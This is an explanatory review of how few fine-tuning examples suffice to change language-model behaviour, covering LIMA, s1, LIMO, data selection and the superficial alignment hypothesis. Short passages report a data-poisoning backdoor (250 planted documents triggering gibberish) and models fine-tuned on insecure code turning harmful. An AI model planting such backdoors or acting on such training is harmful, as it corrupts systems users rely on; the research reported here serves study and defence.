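# How few training examples suffice to install a new behaviour in a large language model

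## What counts as a training example and how the counts are compared

A large language model produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Companies build these models from enormous amounts of text, yet very little further training can change how a finished model behaves. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used 1,000 prompts with answers to turn a model that only continued text into a usable assistant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents among billions of words of ordinary text, and the resulting models produced gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. Such small numbers matter to people who want to adapt a model cheaply or keep one from being corrupted.

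The counts are hard to compare directly. Zhou and colleagues' thousand answers were all of the fine-tuning data, while the 250 documents were a tiny fraction of the training data they were mixed into. Some researchers train on their data once and others dozens of times. They also disagree about what a model must do for the training to count as a success.

### The stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a vast collection of text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts today's leading models at more than a trillion weights, pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. The *International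 AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model. A base model contains a wide range of information but does not consistently answer questions, and may well continue one question with another.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually of prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. The task is still to predict the next token, though developers normally score only the response tokens. Training reduces the loss, which for a prompt x and response tokens y₁, y₂ and so on is −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the sum of the negative log probabilities of each token given everything before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds one bit to the loss, while a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten bits. Text to which the model already gives high probability therefore changes the weights very little.

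In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying supplied ones. A person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An "example" here is usually just a problem, for which the model may write hundreds of different attempts. If the score is simply right or wrong, an attempt of several thousand tokens provides only about one bit of information. On that basis, Thinking Machines estimates that 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each give a model only 320,000 bits.

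LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way of doing either kind of further training while adjusting far fewer weights. It leaves each original table of weights W fixed and adds a correction, W′ = W + γBA, where A and B are thin tables and γ is a constant. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, whereas the thinnest possible A and B have 8,000 between them. On small datasets, LoRA does nearly as well as full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two methods in 72 matched settings. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in every one, but LoRA recovered a median 98% of its improvement. An experiment that used LoRA can therefore be compared with one that used full fine-tuning with little correction.

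### From examples to updates

Suppose a library wants its chatbot to end every answer by recommending a book. The staff write 200 examples, each a reader's question with an answer of about 300 tokens, for a total of about 60,000 response tokens. The training program processes the examples in batches of 20. For each batch, it calculates a small change to the weights that would make those 20 answers more likely on average, then applies that change, which is called an update. Ten updates complete one pass through the dataset, called an epoch.

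The library runs three epochs over the same 200 examples. Each time the model trains on an example counts as one exposure, so the model has 600 exposures and, with a batch size of 20, undergoes 30 updates. In general, exposures are examples times epochs, and updates are exposures divided by batch size.

The effect of the 30 updates also depends on the learning rate, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a multiplier on how far each weight moves. If the rate is too low, the chatbot hardly changes, and if it is too high, training does damage. At the highest rate that O'Neill and colleagues tried with LoRA, an 8-billion-weight Llama model finished 16 runs no better at predicting the desired answers than before training. They found that the best rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning (Thinking Machines puts the ratio nearer ten), so two experiments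 with equal numbers of updates may have changed their models by very different amounts.

For the same number of exposures, smaller batches give more updates. With batches of ten, the library would get 60 updates from the same 600 exposures. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch with batch sizes from 8 to 64, which gives 625 updates for the smallest batches and about 78 for the largest. The smaller batches reached a lower loss. The amount of text in an example also varies. Their four datasets each had 5,000 examples, but the number of response tokens per example differed by a factor of roughly 20 between the shortest and the longest.

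Repetition can matter even more. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, held the number of updates at 51,200 and used batches of one, so each update was one exposure to an example. A 7-billion-weight model trained on 51,200 long worked solutions, seen once each, averaged 17% on three tests of mathematics and science. The same model averaged 39% when it was trained instead on 1,600 of them, seen 32 times each. Reporting the second result as "1,600 examples" gives the correct number of examples but omits the 31 repeat exposures to each one, which made up most of the training.

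Repetition does not always help, and extra exposures do not replace extra examples at a fixed rate. O'Neill and colleagues found that on their business tasks, loss on unseen examples began to rise after about two epochs and the quality of the answers did not improve. Kopiczko and colleagues saw the same rise in loss, but their test scores still went up, and they leave the reason as an open problem. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that when pretraining uses larger batches, repeated text stays about as good as fresh text for more epochs but for fewer updates, so whether larger batches allow more repetition depends on the unit used.

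### Number, share and updates

Researchers report the amount of data as the number of examples, their share of all the data in that stage of training, or the number of updates that use them. These measures can differ widely, as the library's 200 examples show. In the hypothetical cases below, every item has the same length, and the training program shuffles the items before training begins.

| Where the 200 examples go | Number | Share of the data | Updates they take part in |
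|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, in batches of 20, for three epochs | 200 | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| Among 19,800 ordinary examples, in batches of 20, for one epoch | 200 | 1% | about 180 of 1,000 |
| Among 100 million pretraining documents, in batches of 2,000, for one epoch | 200 | 0.0002% | about 200 of 50,000 |

From the top row to the bottom one, the share falls by a factor of 500,000, while the number of updates rises more than sixfold. The updates increase because shuffling scatters the examples so thinly that nearly every one lands in a different batch, where it can affect the weights in a separate update.

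Those chances are not equally strong. When the library trains on its examples alone, all 20 items in a batch recommend a book. In the pretraining case, only one of the 2,000 documents in a batch does, so it contributes 1/2,000 of the average that determines the update. Experiments are needed to show whether such a small effect lasts. That depends on what the other 1,999 documents teach, and they won't counteract the behaviour if they never involve it.

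Each measure suits a different question. The number of examples determines how much work it takes to write them or, for an attacker, to plant them. The share determines how much ordinary data a developer would have to search to find each one. The number of updates is closest to what happens inside the model, and there is some evidence that it matters apart from the number of examples. When Souly and colleagues put more of their planted examples into each batch, the attack needed more examples in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on such data, but leave this for further study.

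### When a number of examples suffices

A behaviour is installed if the model shows it reliably on inputs that were not in its training data. If a library chatbot can recite the 200 answers it was trained on but recommends nothing when a reader asks something new, the training has not installed the behaviour.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which every item is given one of four labels at random. With enough epochs, a model can memorise all the labels in the training set. But there is no rule to learn, so on new items it can do no better than guess, and its loss stays at log₂ 4, or two bits per item.

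The number of examples needed to install a behaviour "reliably" depends on the threshold chosen. If the chatbot recommends a book in 60% of its new answers after 200 examples and in 95% after 500, then 200 examples are enough for someone who only requires a majority, while someone building a product would need 500.

The measure to which the threshold applies also matters. A falling loss is a poor substitute for the behaviour itself. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports small models whose loss on unseen solutions improved while their reasoning scores barely moved or got worse. Even a score on the right task can reflect more than one change. In the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, the model finished only 24% of its responses after one epoch, against 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished response has no final answer to mark, so part of the rise in accuracy came from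 the model learning to finish.

Choosing the test questions is also difficult. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers of a service the company is winding down, advises them to hold back part of the dataset for testing and to keep the two parts equally varied. This will detect memorisation, but it won't show how far the behaviour extends, because the library's held-back questions are still library questions. A chatbot that passes may recommend nothing when someone asks about cooking, writes in French, or is ten messages into a conversation. Showing that the behaviour is general requires test inputs unlike the training data.

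Finally, the result needs a baseline. The original chatbot may already have recommended a book in 15% of its answers, which the library could check by testing it before training. To separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of fine-tuning itself, the library would also need to train a second copy on the same 200 questions, with the same settings but with answers that recommend nothing.

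An experiment by Betley and colleagues in 2025 relied heavily on such a comparison. Models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code showed no such effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself to cause it.

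### Drawing out an ability and building one

Any modern chatbot can recommend a book when prompted, so the library's examples train the model to do by default something it could already do. Teaching it the library's shelf numbers would be different, because no prompt can extract a number that was not in its training data. Researchers call the first kind of training elicitation and the second teaching, or creation. One would expect elicitation to need far less data.

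Eliciting a capability is hard to distinguish from creating one. A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so in a strict sense it can produce almost anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce in practice, within a finite budget of attempts and computation. If a behaviour turns up once in a thousand attempts, the model can already produce it, and training only has to make it common.

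Li and Liu show how much reward a rare response needs to become common in an idealised form of reinforcement learning, where a penalty of strength β holds the model close to its starting point. Training multiplies the odds of response a over response b by exp((Rₐ − R_b)/β), where R is the reward. A response that starts a thousand times rarer than another becomes equally likely once its reward is higher by 6.9β, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. If its starting probability is zero, no reward is large enough. Li and Liu also warn against using the training method to infer whether a behaviour is new. Fine-tuning can pass on behaviour that the model would never have reached, and reinforcement learning often just amplifies behaviour that was already there.

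Donoway and colleagues explain why drawing out an ability can take so few examples. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already give all of these answers, and a single example shows which is wanted. More generally, suppose 1,024 rules seem equally likely and only one of them predicts the answer in the example. That answer removes ten bits of uncertainty about which rule applies, even if it is only a yes or a no.

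Building an ability that has many separate parts offers no such shortcut. Suppose an ability has 100 parts, each example shows one at random, and the model must see them all. The expected number of examples is about 519, because the last few parts take a long time to appear. This is a toy calculation, and real skills don't divide so neatly, but *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast in trained models. A single example often unlocked a large part of a model's best performance when the ability was already present, while teaching a new ability took orders of magnitude more information.

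The same data can therefore be enough for one model but not for another. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation*, 29 worked solutions restored much of the reasoning performance of a model with 32 billion weights but did little or nothing for versions with 7 billion and 1.5 billion. The number of examples needed can also depend on their wording. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends keeping the full instructions in every training prompt, because without them the model must infer the task from the demonstrations and may need more demonstrations.

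Researchers still disagree about how much of fine-tuning is elicitation. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining and later training mostly selects how they are expressed. This is hard to test because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same failures before fine-tuning. Better prompts and more attempts may reveal a hidden ability, but repeated failure does not prove that the ability is absent.

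Some cases fall in between. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on pairs of medical terms and their catalogue identifiers. By the tenth epoch, the model had finished learning the pairs that had left a weak trace in it during pretraining, but it was still learning the others at the twentieth.

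## A thousand curated answers that produce an assistant

In 2023, developers usually turned a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on far more than a thousand examples, sometimes millions. Some then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on people's preferences between responses. To find out how much of this was necessary, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on exactly 1,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning. They named the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means getting a model to respond as its users want.

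### Choosing the examples and training on them

Zhou and colleagues wanted the prompts to differ as much as possible and the answers to read as if one helpful assistant had written them all. They collected most of the examples from websites, took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing, and wrote the rest themselves.

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
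|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 |
| Collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The researchers took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on the answers. They kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10 and was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. They dropped answers written in the first person and answers that referred to other answers. They picked stories from Reddit by hand, because the most popular posts there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, since early trials suggested that a consistent format helped.

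The dataset came to about 750,000 tokens. The wikiHow articles make up a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the text, because they are long. The count of 1,000 also leaves out the work of finding, discarding and writing examples, which Zhou and colleagues named as the main limitation of their approach.

They trained for 15 epochs in batches of 32, so each epoch of 1,000 examples took about 31 updates. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers while its own answers got better, much as Kopiczko and colleagues later saw with worked solutions. Because they couldn't use the loss to decide when to stop, they read the model's answers to 50 additional prompts and chose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from between the 5th and 10th epochs. By then the model had received roughly 156 to 313 updates and trained on each example five to ten times,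 for a total of 5,000 to 10,000 exposures.

### How people rated the answers

The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of the researchers. The two groups had talked beforehand, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this gave them some shared ideas about what to ask. For each prompt, crowd workers compared one answer from LIMA with one from another model and said which was better, or that neither was.

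People rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than the one from GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, in 43% of comparisons. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These percentages include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons. The assistants also had different base models, so it is hard to attribute any particular result to the fine-tuning data.

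The comparison with Alpaca avoids that problem. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same 65-billion-weight LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-generated examples. People tended to prefer LIMA, although the other model had learned from 52 times as many examples. The two datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the result shows that a small number of good examples can work better than a large number of mediocre ones. It doesn't show that 52,000 examples as good as LIMA's would work no better than 1,000.

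Preference comparisons are relative, so the researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers on their own merits. They judged 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, while 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of these prompts resembled some training example in format, so the researchers also tested the model on 20 that resembled none, such as a request for a stand-up routine about an electricity company. Of those answers, 9 were excellent, 7 were acceptable and 4 failed. Twenty prompts is a small sample, but the model evidently behaved like an assistant on kinds of request missing from its training data.

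### Thirty dialogues, six formats and thirteen refusals

None of the 1,000 examples had more than one turn of conversation. In ten live conversations, LIMA could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of them it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then wrote or adapted 30 dialogues and trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples. With the same opening prompts, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The first version could already hold a conversation to some extent, so the 30 dialogues seem to have made an existing ability reliable.

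An early version of LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the parts an answer should have. To address this, the researchers made an even smaller addition of six examples with such requirements, including a product page with set headings. The retrained model could then write a marketing plan with five specified sections, though no marketing plan appeared in its training data. The evidence is thin, since the researchers tried only "a few questions" and printed two results.

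The evidence is even weaker for safety. Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request and explaining why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 where the user had malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit. For example, it suggested a medicine to someone who wanted to drug a neighbour's dog. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without the 13 refusals, so their results don't show whether those examples produced the safe responses.

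Other models did much worse after training on the same data. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, fine-tuned on the LIMA examples. On 100 openly harmful requests, the 7-billion-weight model gave answers of the highest harmfulness grade 84% of the time, up from 66% for its base model. The 13-billion-weight model did so 82% of the time, up from 80%. The models and test prompts differ from those of 2023, but thirteen refusals clearly do not install refusal in general. Learning to follow instructions may even have made the 7-billion-weight model more willing to follow harmful ones.

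### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran experiments on a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on 2,000 examples by default, because training on 1,000 was less stable. They generated five answers to each test prompt and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

The researchers tested diversity by comparing 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where people ask all sorts of questions, with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. Both sets had good answers, but the model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites also differ in other ways. Their test of quality was cleaner because it compared filtered and unfiltered answers from the same site, Stack Exchange. Filtering raised the average grade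 by about half a point.

To test the effect of quantity, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples, up to 16 times the starting number. The grades hardly changed. They concluded that adding examples helps only if the prompts also become more varied and the answers stay good.

The grading scale may have hidden some of the benefit of more data. Only answers made easy to read by headings, bullet points or numbered lists could get the top grade. A model can learn to write that way quickly, and after that its grade has little room to rise. The grader also had no answer key, so it could easily miss a rise in accuracy.

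### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost everything in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes forum quarrels, encyclopedia entries, advertisements and patient explanations. On this view, fine-tuning picks out the patient explanations. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough, and Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis, ran the experiment to test this.

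The 30 dialogues and the six structured examples are the study's best evidence for its hypothesis, because it's hard to believe that so little text taught a model how conversations or marketing plans work. The human ratings support a narrower claim, that a thousand examples can give a strong base model the manner of an assistant. They don't show whether more fine-tuning would add abilities, because the study didn't test skills with right and wrong answers.

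Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran tests of that kind. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics-trained copy got 46.5%. The researchers then had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, compare the two copies' answers using the instructions that Zhou and colleagues had given their judges. It preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the more accurate one 0.24%, which shows that a preference test of this sort can miss a threefold difference in accuracy.

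Preferences sometimes matched accuracy. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained for the task by 57% to 20%, and that copy was also more accurate.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of task examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks, and sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, a model would need 16 times as many examples to double its accuracy. The curve must eventually flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

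These results contradict the claim that a few examples are enough for any task. They are less decisive on whether fine-tuning creates abilities, because an existing skill might also need many examples before a model uses it reliably.

### Separating superficial changes from deeper ones

Chen and colleagues looked for the boundary inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, which produce an internal state h for each position. A final table of weights W converts that state into a score for every possible next token. The researchers kept the earlier layers of a Llama 2 base model fixed and added a correction ΔW to the final table, so that the scores became (W + ΔW)h. They trained the correction to reproduce the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's finished assistant. The correction can make the model favour different words, but it can't alter how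 the earlier layers combine the information in a question. They called whatever the correction reproduces superficial.

For the two Llama 2 sizes, the correction recovered on average 58% of the assistant's improvement in mathematics and 78% in answering questions truthfully. It recovered all of the improvement in safety, and none of the corrected models' answers received the highest harmfulness grade. Much of the difference between base model and assistant lay in the first ten or so tokens of a response. The correction almost eliminated the difference there, but later tokens were harder to match.

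One of their mathematics problems asked for the total price of an order of pastries. The base model added three unit prices and ignored the quantities. With the correction, it set out the steps properly and found the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894 instead of $694. Setting out the steps is a matter of style, yet it brought the model much closer to the right answer, so style and ability are harder to separate than the hypothesis implies.

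The share that counts as superficial also varies by model. Based on the scores Chen and colleagues report, the correction recovered only about 25% of the mathematics improvement for a Mistral model and 38% for a Qwen model. They also trained the correction on questions from the same four collections as the test questions, which partly explains its advantage over the general-purpose LIMA data.

A change to the last layer can imitate much of what an assistant has learned, but ordinary fine-tuning may produce the same behaviour in other ways. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could tell human from AI texts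 well, so the activations contained the necessary information. The models failed to use it in their own answers, which post-training made worse on average.

Two of the models came with saved checkpoints from each stage of training, which let Laubrock join the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The change depended on the early layers. This is consistent with the hypothesis's claim that post-training mostly alters how a model expresses what it has already learned, but not with the idea that only the last step before the output changes.

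Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a fine-tuning dataset. These examples were enough to change how the model used its information. Its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa.

Critics call the hypothesis incomplete because on many tasks a model needs a lot of fine-tuning before its performance stops improving. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that such criticisms rely on the imprecision of words like "knowledge" and "capabilities", and restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of computer programs.

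### When a small selection matches the full dataset

LIMA encouraged researchers to look for automatic ways to pick a few good examples from a large pool. Many worked with Alpaca and related datasets, and models trained on small selections often beat models trained on the full dataset. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4, did better in nearly every evaluation than models trained on all of it. The study attributes this to redundancy and noise in the full set.

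*RAISE* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a small scoring program to predict which examples would help the model most at each point in training, then uses the highest-scoring ones for the next update. With Alpaca and a 3-billion-weight Llama model, this method raised the average score on three multiple-choice tests from 52.7 to 55.5, using 1% as many updates as training on the full dataset. The full dataset raised the score only to 54.3. But a random 1% of Alpaca raised it to 54.2, which is 93% of the full dataset's gain. Alpaca improved these scores so little that almost any small sample captured most of the gain.

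The outcome was different with the carefully assembled public data used to train Tülu 3, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. When Lv and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on all of it, the model's average score rose from 57.1 to 61.5. Training on the 1% they selected gave 59.7, and a random 1% gave only 58.3. No method they tried matched the full data using 1% of the examples, but their own method slightly exceeded it using 5%, with a score of 62.8. They concluded that "less is more" applies mainly when much of the data is poor.

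The two experiments also differ in model size and in what they measured. The Tülu 3 comparison added GSM8K to the three multiple-choice tests, and GSM8K accounts for about 85% of the selection's shortfall at 1%. The extra data mattered most for mathematics, as expected from the error counts of Raghavendra and colleagues.

Selecting from larger pools is harder. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested nine methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples, and many did worse than random selection. The best method took some sample questions from the target task and picked training examples that produced similar internal states in the model. Seven models, each trained on 10,000 examples picked this way for a different task, had an average score of 50.5. A single model for all seven tasks reached 50.8 with 326,000 examples, about 6% of the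 pool, and 50.9 with the entire pool.

So a developer with one narrow task might need only 10,000 examples, while one building a general-purpose assistant needs many more. Even the 6% selection was 326 times the size of LIMA's dataset.

### Why developers still use millions of examples

Published datasets have kept growing. *Tülu 3*'s fine-tuning set has 939,000 examples, and NVIDIA has released more than 40 million for its Llama-Nemotron models, according to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026). *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of how its team turned a public base model into an assistant at Amazon, which allows a detailed comparison.

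| | Zhou and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the base model | 65 billion | 106 billion, with 12 billion active at a time |
| Fine-tuning examples | 1,000 | 9,014,929 |
| Tokens in the dataset | about 750,000 | 44.5 billion |
| Batch size | 32 | 4,096 |
| Updates before the chosen checkpoint | about 156 to 313 | 3,799 |
| Reinforcement learning afterwards | none | seven stages |

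Chang and colleagues used about 9,000 times as many examples as Zhou and colleagues but only 12 to 24 times as many updates, because their batches were much larger.

Much of the difference comes from what developers now expect an assistant to do. General conversation, the category closest to LIMA, makes up 18% of the newer examples and 12% of the tokens that the model learned to produce. The largest category, with 3.6 million examples, covers software tool use. Mathematics and long programming tasks together make up under a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the tokens, because each example can include a long chain of reasoning or many rounds of work, which the thousand answers to forum questions do not contain.

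Fine-tuning also has to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The programs that score its attempts can only read answers in a predictable format, and they have nothing to reward if the model never solves a problem. Chang and colleagues therefore aimed for broad coverage and stable formats, so that later stages could improve skills the model already had to some degree.

Large datasets have also become cheap. Every example in *Rufus-Air* came from one of 17 public datasets, many of them written by other AI models, and the team paid for no new human writing. But careful selection can require a lot of computation. Lv and colleagues estimate that their method takes about 1.9 times as much as training on everything, although the selection can be reused. Ivison and colleagues found that their best method justified its extra computation only for selections of roughly 326,000 examples or more.

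The *Rufus-Air* run might have reached the same scores with far fewer than nine million examples. Its scores on held-out tests levelled off during the first of three epochs, even though the loss kept falling. Chang and colleagues did not report training on a smaller subset to check.

A large volume of training data also left some gaps. After fine-tuning and two stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning and programming, the model scored only 31.1% on a test of following instructions across several turns of a conversation. A further stage of reinforcement learning aimed at that skill raised the score to 55.8%. LIMA had needed only 30 dialogues to become much better at conversation, but its ten test chats did not require it to track layered and changing instructions.

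## Mathematical reasoning from a thousand solutions or a single problem

Solving competition mathematics seems much harder to install than an assistant's manner, because the model has to work on a problem for thousands of tokens, check its own steps and try another approach when one fails. In early 2025, two groups tried to install this behaviour by fine-tuning on about a thousand worked solutions, and a third used reinforcement learning on a single problem.

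### A thousand reasoning traces

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba had fine-tuned as an assistant. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, most of them mathematical. For each question, one of Google's Gemini models wrote a reasoning trace (the working before the answer) and an answer.

To cut this pool to 1,000, they first removed badly formatted items and every question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or a smaller version of it could already solve, which left 24,496. They filled 384 of the 1,000 places with questions from sources they trusted, including earlier years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the MATH and GPQA collections. They filled the rest by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring long traces. The test questions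 also came from AIME, MATH and GPQA, but the researchers checked that none of them overlapped with the training set.

The final set had 4.7 million tokens, about six times as much text as LIMA's thousand answers. Muennighoff and colleagues trained for five epochs in batches of 16, a total of 315 updates, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the solutions were correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

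They tested the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, on 500 competition problems from MATH (known as MATH500) and on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They also trained the same model on other selections from the pool.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Random selection | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
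| Spread evenly across subjects | 1,000 | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| Final selection | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Whole pool | about 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the thousand chosen solutions worked about as well as training on the whole pool, and took 7 hours of processor time instead of 394. But the comparison is imprecise because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The 95% interval for the whole pool's advantage on that exam runs from −13 to +20 points. On MATH500 all four training sets gave similar scores, and even a thousand solutions picked at random produced most of the gain.

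The model's best published AIME score, 56.7%, also depends on a trick that needs no training. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, a program deletes the marker and inserts the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. This added two correct answers on the exam.

Two other experiments kept the same 1,000 questions but changed the solutions. In one, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off the end of 74% of the training examples. The resulting model did not reliably learn how to finish, used about three times as many tokens per AIME problem, and got only 30.0% right. In the other, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with ones from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek's own 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples.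 On the 2024 exam, the model trained on a thousand examples scored 56.7%, while published scores for DeepSeek's model range from 58.3% to 72.6%, so it is unclear whether a thousand examples can fully match it.

### 817 solutions, and what the model already knew

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 examples. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that R1 and other strong models solved too often. They collected solutions from people and AI models, kept only those with the right final answer, and chose the ones that explained hard steps in detail and checked intermediate results.

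The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its average over ten tests rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a starting score ten points higher for the same model on the same exam. They took one attempt at each problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts, so the gains in the two studies are not directly comparable.

Ye and colleagues also trained the model separately on two much larger public datasets. Its average fell to 32.3% with 100,000 examples from NuminaMath and rose to 58.3% with 114,000 from OpenThoughts. NuminaMath's solutions are mostly short, so that comparison tests the style of the solutions as much as their number. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because R1 wrote its solutions, and the AIME scores were much closer, at 50.2% with OpenThoughts and 57.1% with the small dataset.

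The difficulty of the problems mattered even when R1 wrote all the solutions. Ye and colleagues compared training on 500 easy problems from MATH, 500 harder ones from MATH and 500 from past AIME exams. The AIME problems gave the best AIME score, 51.5%, and the choice of problems alone made a difference of 16 points. Training on problems from the same exam may explain some of this, but the AIME problems also gave the best result on MATH500.

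One objection to both studies is that the fine-tuning data contributed little, because the model had already seen an enormous amount of mathematics. Ye and colleagues largely agree, noting that Llama 3's pretraining included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, about twice the size of Llama 2's entire dataset. They propose that the number of examples needed depends less on the difficulty of the task than on how complete the model's existing knowledge is. To test this, they trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, against 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. The two models differ in more than their mathematical pretraining, but the result shows that 817 examples are not enough for every large model.

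Muennighoff and colleagues likewise think their examples activated an ability the model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this interpretation of the s1 result. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* supports it with different evidence, a 4,358-bit program that raised a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2% on school mathematics.

### When more solutions still help

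In 2024, before either study, Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples. The rise was more regular in mathematics, programming and questions that combine several facts than in instruction following. Larger models gained more from additional data than smaller ones did.

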